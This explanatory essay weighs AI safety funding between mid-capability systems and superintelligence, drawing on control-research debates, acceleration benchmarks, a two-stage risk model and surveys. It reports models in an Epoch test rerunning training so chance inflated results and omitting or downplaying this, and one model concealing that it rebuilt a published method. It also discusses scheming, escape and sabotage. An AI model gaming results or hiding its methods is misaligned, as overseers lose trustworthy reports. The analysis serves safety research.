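Wentworth was criticizing research on stopping early scheming AIs from doing serious harm. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of this research, accepted in the comments that Wentworth had described its main limits. But Shlegeris found the post very unconvincing as a reason to give the research less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. Shlegeris thought it seemed "quite robustly good" to prevent an early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research. In this view, those who would ignore the danger bear part of the burden of proof.

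Shlegeris said he had not published a detailed estimate of how much the danger matters partly because it depends on complicated forecasts. For example, escaped AIs might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have avoided, so an early failure that killed nobody could still lead to a permanent disaster. This possibility weakens Wentworth's division of the risk, because a disaster caused by superintelligence may have begun with an earlier system.

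About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their main disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. The exchange therefore identifies where a funder needs evidence but provides little of it. It also leaves out accidents and misuse, which are central to the case for putting mid-capability AI first. Wentworth says that early AI probably won't kill everyone "via scheming or otherwise", but the post is mainly about scheming.

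### How long the mid-capability stage might last

The case for putting superintelligence first is stronger if the mid-capability stage is short. *The Problem* predicts that it will be, citing the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has clear rules and an exact score. Whether other abilities will improve as fast depends partly on how much AI research AI can do itself.

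METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI research and development was accelerating at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

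If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 5%, doubling the pace to cut the mid-capability stage from ten years to five would lower the total risk from about 40% to about 23%. This assumes that the faster pace wouldn't also raise the yearly chance.

#### Skill at running experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI designs experiments and learns from the results. In each of its eight tasks, the model under test describes experiments in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, codes and runs the experiments. This separates research judgement from programming skill. The tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

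Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and took the best attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach a given score. A model that matches the expert's score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before then, it doubled every 14 months.

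Progress has been much slower on a second measure, the quality of a model's final result relative to the expert's. That quality has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The two trends can differ because later experiments usually bring smaller gains, so a model can match the expert's final score in half the time and then end only slightly ahead. Doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain in a year, while doubling every 14.6 months is a gain of about 1.8 times. The mid-capability stage is likely to be short if the cost of experiments is holding AI research back, and longer if the field needs results that current approaches can't reach.

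TasteVal provides little evidence about whether models can come up with new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as their final answers, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. But none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to study, improve just as fast. Evidence from political science gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. *Can AI Out-Research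 My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In a second model that Jaffe and Sherburn tried, self-reinforcing progress depends heavily on removing people from the research process. Progress reinforces itself under most sets of assumptions if AI runs all the research, but only under the more favourable ones if a third of research spending still goes to human researchers. With that share going to humans, progress is never self-reinforcing once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

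#### Whole research projects

AI doesn't yet do whole projects well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, and neither had seen the human method or could search the internet for it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

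Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, without disclosing it. The models therefore still had trouble carrying out a known idea, as well as finding a new one. This suggests that people will still be needed for some time, which would lengthen the mid-capability stage. But Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and a test of a single invention can't show when the remaining gap will close.

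The same test produced real examples of slop. Both of the original models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Epoch AI's researchers caught this by checking every result, and had a human method to compare the results with. People checking a plan to align superintelligence would have no human method to compare it with.

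Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found similar limits with less structured questions. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. (The reviewers knew that AI had written them, which may have affected the scores.)

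The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. This is modest evidence against Wentworth's story, because AI criticism did expose bad work. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

#### Research without a score

On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, so the models couldn't see their scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and human experts might also have done worse without a score.

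The commenter asked why a sloppy AI would be good at improving itself. If the pattern holds, it could be because much of the research that makes AI more capable comes with a score. Research on aligning superintelligence mostly doesn't, so AI could bring superintelligence closer without speeding up alignment research as much. People working on alignment would then have less time than they expected.

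## Views that divide the effort

If AI speeds up capability research before it speeds up safety research, the most dangerous period may fall between the first human-level systems and a full superintelligence. Several writers who take this possibility seriously argue against choosing between safety work on incoherent mid-capability systems and safety work on superintelligence. Some would spread effort over several periods, and others would move much of it from AI systems to the institutions around them.

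### Where the danger peaks

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, compares stages of AI development by their safety tax, the share of effort that must go to safety to keep a technology safe at a given level of capability. The tax can change as capability grows, so it can describe both problems that people solve once and problems that need constant effort. Cotton-Barratt counts only existential risk.

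Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for early AGI, meaning systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning. Such a system would struggle to build a power base. It could work through a crime syndicate, but it would face criminals already using AI. It would have great difficulty setting up a secret AI laboratory because of the computing power required. It might hide inside a leading AI company and steer the company's work, but the company would be looking for this and would hold the physical power. The AI would therefore have to stay far better informed than the company.

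These reasons apply to AIs that seek power, not to accidents or people who use an AI to make a weapon. Cotton-Barratt thinks a disaster at this stage would be more likely to fall short of an existential one. A funder who also gives weight to recoverable disasters should therefore put the early tax higher.

Cotton-Barratt also expects a fairly low tax for strong superintelligence, because some ways of building a mind must produce thinking that is both useful and safe, and researchers would have had time to find them by then. Moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the theory, and developers would have had practice with systems that were already dangerous. These advantages help only if humanity survives the period before strong superintelligence.

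In that period, AI may be superhuman in some research fields but not others. Before it, no field can get very far ahead, because people still set the pace. After it, AI can speed up every field, and progress depends on where people direct the computing power. During it, capability research is more likely to lead than safety research because its results are easier to measure. Safety research may also need what Cotton-Barratt calls philosophical competence, the ability to recognise which directions are safer. Cotton-Barratt grants that safety research could pull ahead instead, but the period would still be risky as long as capability research might do so.

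Neither side's programme fully covers the peak. Cotton-Barratt calls this the era of mild to moderate superintelligence, but expects people to remain better than AI at some things for much of it. Some of these systems might still need people to run the economy. A funder who prepared only for today's clumsy agents and a fully capable superintelligence could overlook them.

To use made-up numbers, suppose developers will devote at most 20% of their effort to safety, and the safety tax is 5% for early AGI, 40% at the peak and 10% for strong superintelligence. They would fall short only at the peak. Cotton-Barratt recommends more work on agreements between companies or governments, which in this example could raise the effort to 40%, and on AI tools that speed up safety research, which could lower the tax to 20%. Like Shlegeris, Cotton-Barratt would also keep up safety work on early systems,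 because nobody can go back and do it later.

This advice depends on the shape of the curve, about which Cotton-Barratt is "not super confident". Early work would deserve more effort if an early system could do permanent harm, and work aimed directly at superintelligence would deserve more if the tax stayed high. Will Aldred, a commenter, raised the second possibility, putting only a 30% or 40% chance on a superintelligence being philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what its developers wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment research needs only a weaker skill, reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can yet test. Developers could train for it on toy problems where they know the answers. The predicted fall in the tax depends on whether that skill would carry over to real alignment problems, which is an open question.

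*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal post from early 2025 by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, places the disaster in much the same period but finds it much harder to say what to do. In its scenario, developers can align transformative AI well enough to profit from it but don't know how to align superintelligence. Going from transformative AI to superintelligence takes six months to three years, and at least three companies start that transition within six months of one another. Accidents are common, and some kill people. AIs regularly try to deceive their developers, but no single failure seems bad enough to justify stopping.

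Several dangers then grow at once, including war, an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by a company or country, and rogue AI. One of them leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and everyone involved can blame someone else. The post concludes that no single part of the problem deserves most of the effort. It suggests that more people adopt a "triage mode" as evidence for short timelines grows, dropping projects that have no clear way to reduce risk within a year. That would rule out much of the slow research that people who would put superintelligence first want to fund.

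The triage advice assumes that AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, so slower progress would make longer projects worthwhile again. A single company with a clear lead would also make it easier to decide where to direct effort. The advice also assumes that voters would not at first treat AI as a core issue, which already looks doubtful. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that a broad backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence partly defined the US midterm elections of November 2026. Plans that need political support may therefore be more realistic than the post implies.

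### How earlier AI changes the later problem

Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, which Cotton-Barratt co-wrote, argues that by the time superintelligence arrives, earlier AI may have changed who holds power, how people make decisions and what tools they have. People preparing for superintelligence often picture it arriving in a world much like today's. The paper describes three possible paths, each calling for different preparation.

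| Path | What happens before superintelligence | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement | Prepare to automate safety research and to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up growth and research, and people learn by trial and error to handle human-level agents | Plan how to use huge amounts of AI labour well, and what to do if governments can't keep up with private groups |
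| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate | Guard against AI that misleads its users, and prepare for more ambitious cooperation |

On this view, someone who works only on the final challenge is betting on the silent explosion. Forethought considers two beliefs that could justify the bet. One is that progress will be too fast for earlier AI to spread and change much. The other is that effort is unusually effective in a silent explosion, because few other people would be working on the problem. Forethought finds neither very convincing. Technology seldom advances in large jumps, about a billion people already used chatbots every week when the article appeared, and the measures people propose for a silent explosion often seem weak. It calls that last point a subjective judgement and doesn't think the bet is clearly wrong.

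AI has already become a political issue in the 2026 elections, which is also evidence against a silent explosion. But METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is a reason to keep the possibility open. Even if AI is unpopular and widely used, it can still improve faster than governments can respond.

Forethought advises influencing early changes in order to improve later ones. Funders could speed up tools that help people cooperate, so that they exist before superintelligence does. They could also pay for technical and legal rules for agents of roughly human ability. On this view, work on mid-capability systems has a purpose even if those systems never threaten humanity, because societies that learn to manage them may cope better with stronger ones. Forethought adds that AI may eventually do so much work on later problems that human efforts on them today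 will hardly matter. But it doesn't conclude that the earliest change always deserves the most attention, since small changes tend to come before large ones.

Strong evidence for a silent explosion would reverse much of this advice. People should then concentrate on aligning the first superintelligent systems and leave most other problems until those systems can help solve them.

### Dangers that alignment leaves in place

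An AI that does what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power AI confers, whether people or rogue systems end up using it. Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but advanced AI could find one sooner and put it within reach of many more people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had some scientifically trained members, used chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people, but its attacks had only limited success. With advanced AI, a similar group might one day have the equivalent of a team of brilliant scientists. One company's AI might refuse to help, but someone else could build or modify an AI that would.

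Nielsen calls alignment a subsidiary goal that can get in the way of the main one. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed with the public, and its great success helped start the race towards superintelligence. Companies will keep paying for alignment because it makes their products more attractive. Nielsen therefore advises people to work on safety that the market doesn't supply, such as governance, a slowdown, and defences outside the AI companies. By the same reasoning, a foundation should be wary of funding work to make commercial agents more reliable.

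This argument is stronger against some kinds of alignment research than others. Nielsen's rule applies only so far as the market supplies the work, so it still allows charitable funding of research that companies neglect, such as work on faults that would appear only in a superintelligence.

Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, raised the possibility that a single AI comes to dominate the world. Its aims would then decide humanity's future, so alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen replied that companies would still supply plenty of alignment work, and that such work has so far probably brought a dominant AI closer while making one less likely to emerge. Nielsen's advice would change if companies stopped supplying that work. Good evidence that no recipe for ruin exists would also weaken the argument, but Nielsen concedes that informed people disagree about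 this mostly on intuition.

Safety measures outside the product can be expensive. Safer matches could not have replaced the about $273 billion that the United States spent on fire protection in 2014. Much of that protection was built into ordinary buildings, and the country still lost $55 billion to fire.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want more defences outside AI systems, but they expect AI to change society more slowly. They think AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics for assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They also disagree with people who want to keep institutions as they are. For example, they would look for ways to speed up testing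 if AI designed drugs faster than doctors could test them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad set of defences and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience has a clear advantage when nobody knows which system will cause a disaster. Spare hospital capacity is useful in a pandemic whether the disease came from an animal, a person or an AI. That capacity would be much less useful against a superintelligence that was still running and could prevent a recovery.

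How much effort should go to resilience therefore depends partly on how soon AI can improve itself without people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to track this with regular tests like the one in which reviewers rejected two papers by AI agents. If later agents succeeded, that would strengthen the case for moving effort towards superintelligence, but it wouldn't show that hospitals or governments could change any faster.

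### Anthropic's pause and delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes steps by the company that address both current models and stronger ones (Amodei, 2026). Two of these steps concern models that already exist. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited the use of one model inside the company while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

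Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve alignment and to make its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, harder to steal. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

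Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. It estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime. Amodei expects that research to make up some of the lost time, "but far from all" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

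A less conspicuous measure than delaying pretraining might slow progress more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping to this wait as AI took over more of the research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would postpone it by about two months. The wait has more effect because it applies to each new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining only once.

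These estimates measure the time gained but not what people do with it. If the reassigned staff find better ways to secure or align the next model, the pretraining delay could be worth far more than three days. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would want development to resume as slowly as possible without America losing its lead.

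Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If that is right, Anthropic's better filters are a more adequate response to the danger from today's systems than its six-week delay is to the danger from superintelligence.

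Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In January, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

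## A two-stage calculation of where effort counts most

Anthropic can work on its misuse filters and postpone a training run in the same month, but a foundation with one grant left has to choose. It therefore needs a rough idea of how much each kind of work would improve humanity's chances. A simple model shows which estimates matter.

Divide the future into two stages. In the first, mid-capability systems are the strongest AI there is. In the second, someone may build superintelligence. Humanity avoids a permanent disaster only if it gets through both stages, and its chance of doing so is

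*S* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *q* × *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the risk of a permanent disaster from mid-capability AI, *q* is the chance that someone builds superintelligence if humanity avoids that disaster, and *p*₂ is the risk of a permanent disaster if they do. The model leaves out dangers that don't come from AI.

The starting figures come from a LessWrong comment on Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*. The commenter liked Wentworth's two-stage picture and made up numbers for it, setting *p*₁ at 10%, *p*₂ at 99%, and *q* at 1, which means superintelligence is certain to come. That makes *S* 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter also assumed that an extra billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving whichever stage it was spent on. Spending it on the first stage would cut *p*₁ to 5% and raise *S* to 0.95%. Spending it on the second would cut *p*₂ to 98% and raise *S* to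 1.8%.

The commenter concluded that both kinds of work deserve billions of dollars. Even the less effective kind, work on mid-capability systems, would save about four million people alive today in expectation, at roughly $250 each. But a funder who can afford only one would achieve 18 times as much by funding work on superintelligence, which supports Wentworth's view of priorities.

The result follows from a general rule. Let *s* be the chance of surviving a stage, so the log-odds of survival are ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A small increase in log-odds raises *s* at a rate of *s*(1 − *s*), and therefore raises ln *s* at a rate of 1 − *s*, which is the risk at that stage. When *q* is 1, ln *S* is the sum of ln *s* for the two stages, so a small increase in log-odds raises ln *S* at a rate of *p*₁ = 0.10 in the first stage and *p*₂ = 0.99 in the second. If superintelligence is certain to come and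 a given amount of money raises the log-odds equally at both stages, the money should go to the more dangerous stage.

The commenter's 10% came from Wentworth's range of 2% to 20% for successful scheming by early AI. Incoherent systems would scheme poorly, but they could still cause accidents, and people could misuse them, so their *p*₁ needs a separate estimate.

### If superintelligence may never come

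The commenter's calculation ends there. The ones below extend it, and their inputs are illustrations except where they come from a named source.

If *q* is 0.5, *S* is 45.5%. Cutting *p*₁ to 5% raises *S* to 48.0%, while cutting *p*₂ to 98% raises it only to 45.9%, so the ranking reverses.

When superintelligence is certain (*q* = 1), humanity survives only if superintelligence turns out well, so doubling that slim chance doubles *S*. When *q* is 0.5, nearly all of *S* comes from futures where nobody builds superintelligence. Making superintelligence slightly safer doesn't help in those futures, but humanity still has to survive the first stage. For these two cuts in risk, the ranking reverses when *q* is about 0.85.

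Lowering *q* from 0.5 to 0.4 does more than either cut, raising *S* to 54.4%. Each percentage point off *q* adds (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ points to *S*, so people who are more pessimistic about alignment have more to gain from not building. This is why MIRI can, without contradiction, call superintelligence the main danger and still put an off switch ahead of alignment research. The last row of the table shows how little the same change adds to *S* for someone who puts *p*₂ at 20%.

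| Starting estimates | *S* with no extra work | *p*₁ halved | Odds of surviving superintelligence roughly doubled | *q* lower by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1, *p*₁ = 10%, *p*₂ = 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| *q* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 10%, *p*₂ = 99% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 45.9% | 54.4% |
| *q* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 1%, *p*₂ = 99% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| *q* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 10%, *p*₂ = 20% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 85.0% | 82.8% |

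The last column needs care, because nobody knows how much effort it would take to lower *q* by 0.1. The model also ignores any benefits of a well-aligned superintelligence, which biases it against building one. A halt could also leave the world with mid-capability systems for longer. In the second row, lowering *q* to 0.4 stops being worthwhile if the longer wait raises *p*₁ from 10% to about 25%. A halt that also restricted mid-capability systems would carry less of this risk.

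### How large the first-stage risk is

In the table's third row, *p*₁ is only 1%, and work on superintelligence again counts for more than work on the first stage. With *q* at 0.5 and *p*₂ at 99%, the two kinds of work count equally when *p*₁ is about 2%.

Expert surveys help somewhat with this estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world where companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective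 precautions.

Three risks tied for the highest average severity: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states), and weapons and cyberattacks. Centralisation of power and false information scored slightly lower. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% from dangerous capabilities, 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% from misaligned AI. When choosing their top three concerns from the whole list, they picked weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8%.

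None of these figures is an estimate of *p*₁, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and humanity could recover from either. The survey also sorted risks by type rather than by AI capability, so "dangerous capabilities" covers misuse, misalignment and accidents at any capability level. If one in twenty catastrophes in that category were permanent, the category would contribute about 1% to *p*₁.

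The death threshold greatly affects the estimates. Saeri and colleagues mention earlier forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths instead of one million and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people made those forecasts, before the models of 2026 existed. The Delphi experts may also worry more than most, since some volunteered and each rated only risks in their own field. Together, this evidence makes 10% look high for *permanent* disaster by 2030 from systems that don't scheme, but it doesn't rule out 2%.

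### Transfer and tractability

The calculation so far assumes that work on one stage does nothing for the other. Suppose instead that each gain in log-odds at the first stage brings a fraction *t* of that gain at the second. When *q* is 1, first-stage work is worth *p*₁ + *t* × *p*₂. With the commenter's risks, transfer of 10% roughly doubles its value, from 0.10 to about 0.20, and transfer of −10% removes almost all of it. Transfer could be negative if training agents to plan more carefully also made later systems better at scheming. When *q* is 0.5, transfer matters much less, because a small gain at the second stage is worth only about a tenth as much as the same gain at the first.

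Wentworth claims that most researchers working on controlling early AI don't expect their methods to generalise to superintelligence. Shlegeris replied in the comments that the methods probably also reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models. If so, the work could help in the period that Cotton-Barratt thinks is most dangerous, even if it fails later.

The commenter assumed that tractability, the amount of risk a given amount of work removes, was equal at both stages. But with *q* at 1, a billion dollars spent on superintelligence would only have to cut *p*₂ from 99% to 98.94% to match the first-stage work. A funder would have to think alignment research almost hopeless to prefer the first stage on these figures, and someone that pessimistic has a strong reason to try to lower *q*.

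The Delphi panel provides weak evidence on tractability. The experts expected pragmatic precautions to roughly halve the chance of catastrophe, to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for misalignment, which fits the commenter's assumption. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work, and each expert may have imagined a different set.

Adding safety techniques may also achieve less than it appears to. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine when several techniques would fail together. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 10%. Even in a middle case, where half of each technique's failures come from one shared cause, all ten fail together about 5% of the time, so adding nine techniques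 to the first only about halves the chance of failure.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three easiest for companies to adopt are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model's answers to train a stronger one. These three have nearly the same weaknesses. All could fail if a model learned early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer proved about as hard as producing one. Techniques with fewer shared weaknesses tend to be harder to adopt. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and that would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

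The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but it gives a funder reason to doubt that another variant of training on ratings would add much safety at either stage. Four of the seven techniques may also not transfer from the first stage to the second, because they could fail when AI becomes far more capable or improves in sudden jumps, and those changes are what would separate the two stages.

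### Who already works on what

If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumed, an extra researcher adds less in an area where many already work. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* states the resulting rule that people should move between areas until one more unit of work in either would reduce the risk by the same amount.

Published papers give one measure of how effort is currently divided. Silva (2026) argues in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety research neglects racial harm, and tests this by classifying papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 69,290 papers, 2,182 were about safety. The table shows the main topics.

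| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside models) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 1.7% |
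| Control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk, combined | 28 | 1.3% |

Agent foundations, much of which concerns very powerful systems, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers stayed about the same, at roughly six in 2020 and eight in 2025, while the rest of the field grew.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure how much work some topics get. Silva used language models to sort titles and abstracts, applied a narrow definition of safety, and left out workshops and company reports. Only 11 of the papers were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Yet *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the combined technical staff of three organisations that specialise in evaluating AI models, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, at about 100.

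That analysis estimated that there were roughly 600 full-time technical safety staff and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The figures are educated guesses from websites and LinkedIn, and one reader inferred from past revisions that they could be 50% to 100% too low. The three active organisations listed under agent foundations had about eight staff between them.

The counts depend even more on how the work is defined. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of existing models, mostly in the teams that prepare AI companies' models for release, and that only 10 to 50 work on removing dangerous knowledge from models. None of these counts separates work on mid-capability AI from work on superintelligence, but they suggest that studying and improving current models is crowded, while the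 theory of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities are short of people.

A July 2026 post, *i think alignment work is more promising than control work*, tries to turn such counts into advice. (Control here means preventing harm from an AI even if it is misaligned.) The post estimates that about 180 of 750 technical staff at established organisations work on alignment and 40 on control. It estimates that control work is twice as valuable because it is more neglected, but about four times less effective for other reasons. Additional alignment work would therefore be about twice as valuable as additional control work, so the post recommends roughly doubling the ratio of alignment to control staff, to 8:1.

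The earlier post that stated the rule gave a rough guess of close to 50:50. The two splits differ so widely because staff numbers are only one input, and each author used their own judgement to estimate how effective the work is. Neither split shows whether mid-capability AI should take priority over superintelligence, since much alignment work is also on early systems.

A commenter on the July post made the same point as Nielsen about work that AI companies would do anyway, and the author agreed. If companies did half of all the work and already favoured alignment by 16:1, everyone else would need a ratio of only about 5:1 to bring the whole field to 8:1.

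### How much a recoverable disaster counts

*S* does not count recoverable disasters. In the commenter's figures, a billion dollars spent on superintelligence raises *S* by 0.85 percentage points more than the same money spent on the first stage. Suppose the first-stage work also cuts the chance of a recoverable disaster by 10 percentage points, about what the Delphi panel expected precautions to achieve for dangerous capabilities. The two options are then equally good if a recoverable disaster is 8.5% as bad as a permanent one.

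If only the deaths of people alive today count, and a permanent disaster means extinction, a disaster would have to kill about 700 million people before preventing it changed the ranking. In the table's third row, where *q* is 0.5 and *p*₁ is 1%, the figure is about 200 million. Counting future generations as well would raise both figures. Disasters at the Delphi panel's threshold of one million deaths are terrible, but preventing them wouldn't change the ranking in any of these cases. A smaller disaster could matter more indirectly, if it led governments to lower *q* or *p*₂.

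### The estimates that decide the dispute

- **Permanent harm from mid-capability AI (*p*₁).** This combines the chance of a disaster with the chance that humanity never recovers from it. People who agree on the first may differ greatly on the second.
- **Whether anyone builds superintelligence (*q*).** This depends on politics as well as technology, and a funder may be able to change it.
- **The risk from superintelligence if someone builds it (*p*₂).** A very high estimate favours alignment research if superintelligence is unavoidable, and favours prevention if it isn't.
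- **Transfer.** Its sign matters as well as its size, because work that makes early systems safer could make later ones more dangerous.
- **What one more researcher or grant would achieve.** This depends on how hard the problem is, who already works on it, what companies will do unprompted, and whether a new technique fails in the same conditions as the old ones.
- **The weight given to recoverable disasters.** This is partly a moral judgement, which better forecasts can't settle.

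## Whether failures become less coherent as models improve

Several of the estimates that decide the dispute depend on how AI systems fail, which researchers can study in existing models. If a capable AI usually fails by doing something different and senseless each time, people could catch many of its mistakes by running it several times and comparing the results. Comparing runs won't expose the failure if the AI pursues the same wrong aim every time, because the results will agree.

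### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and Sohl-Dickstein expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system grew more complex.

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 friends with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The correlation was strong for living things and AI models, and moderate for institutions.

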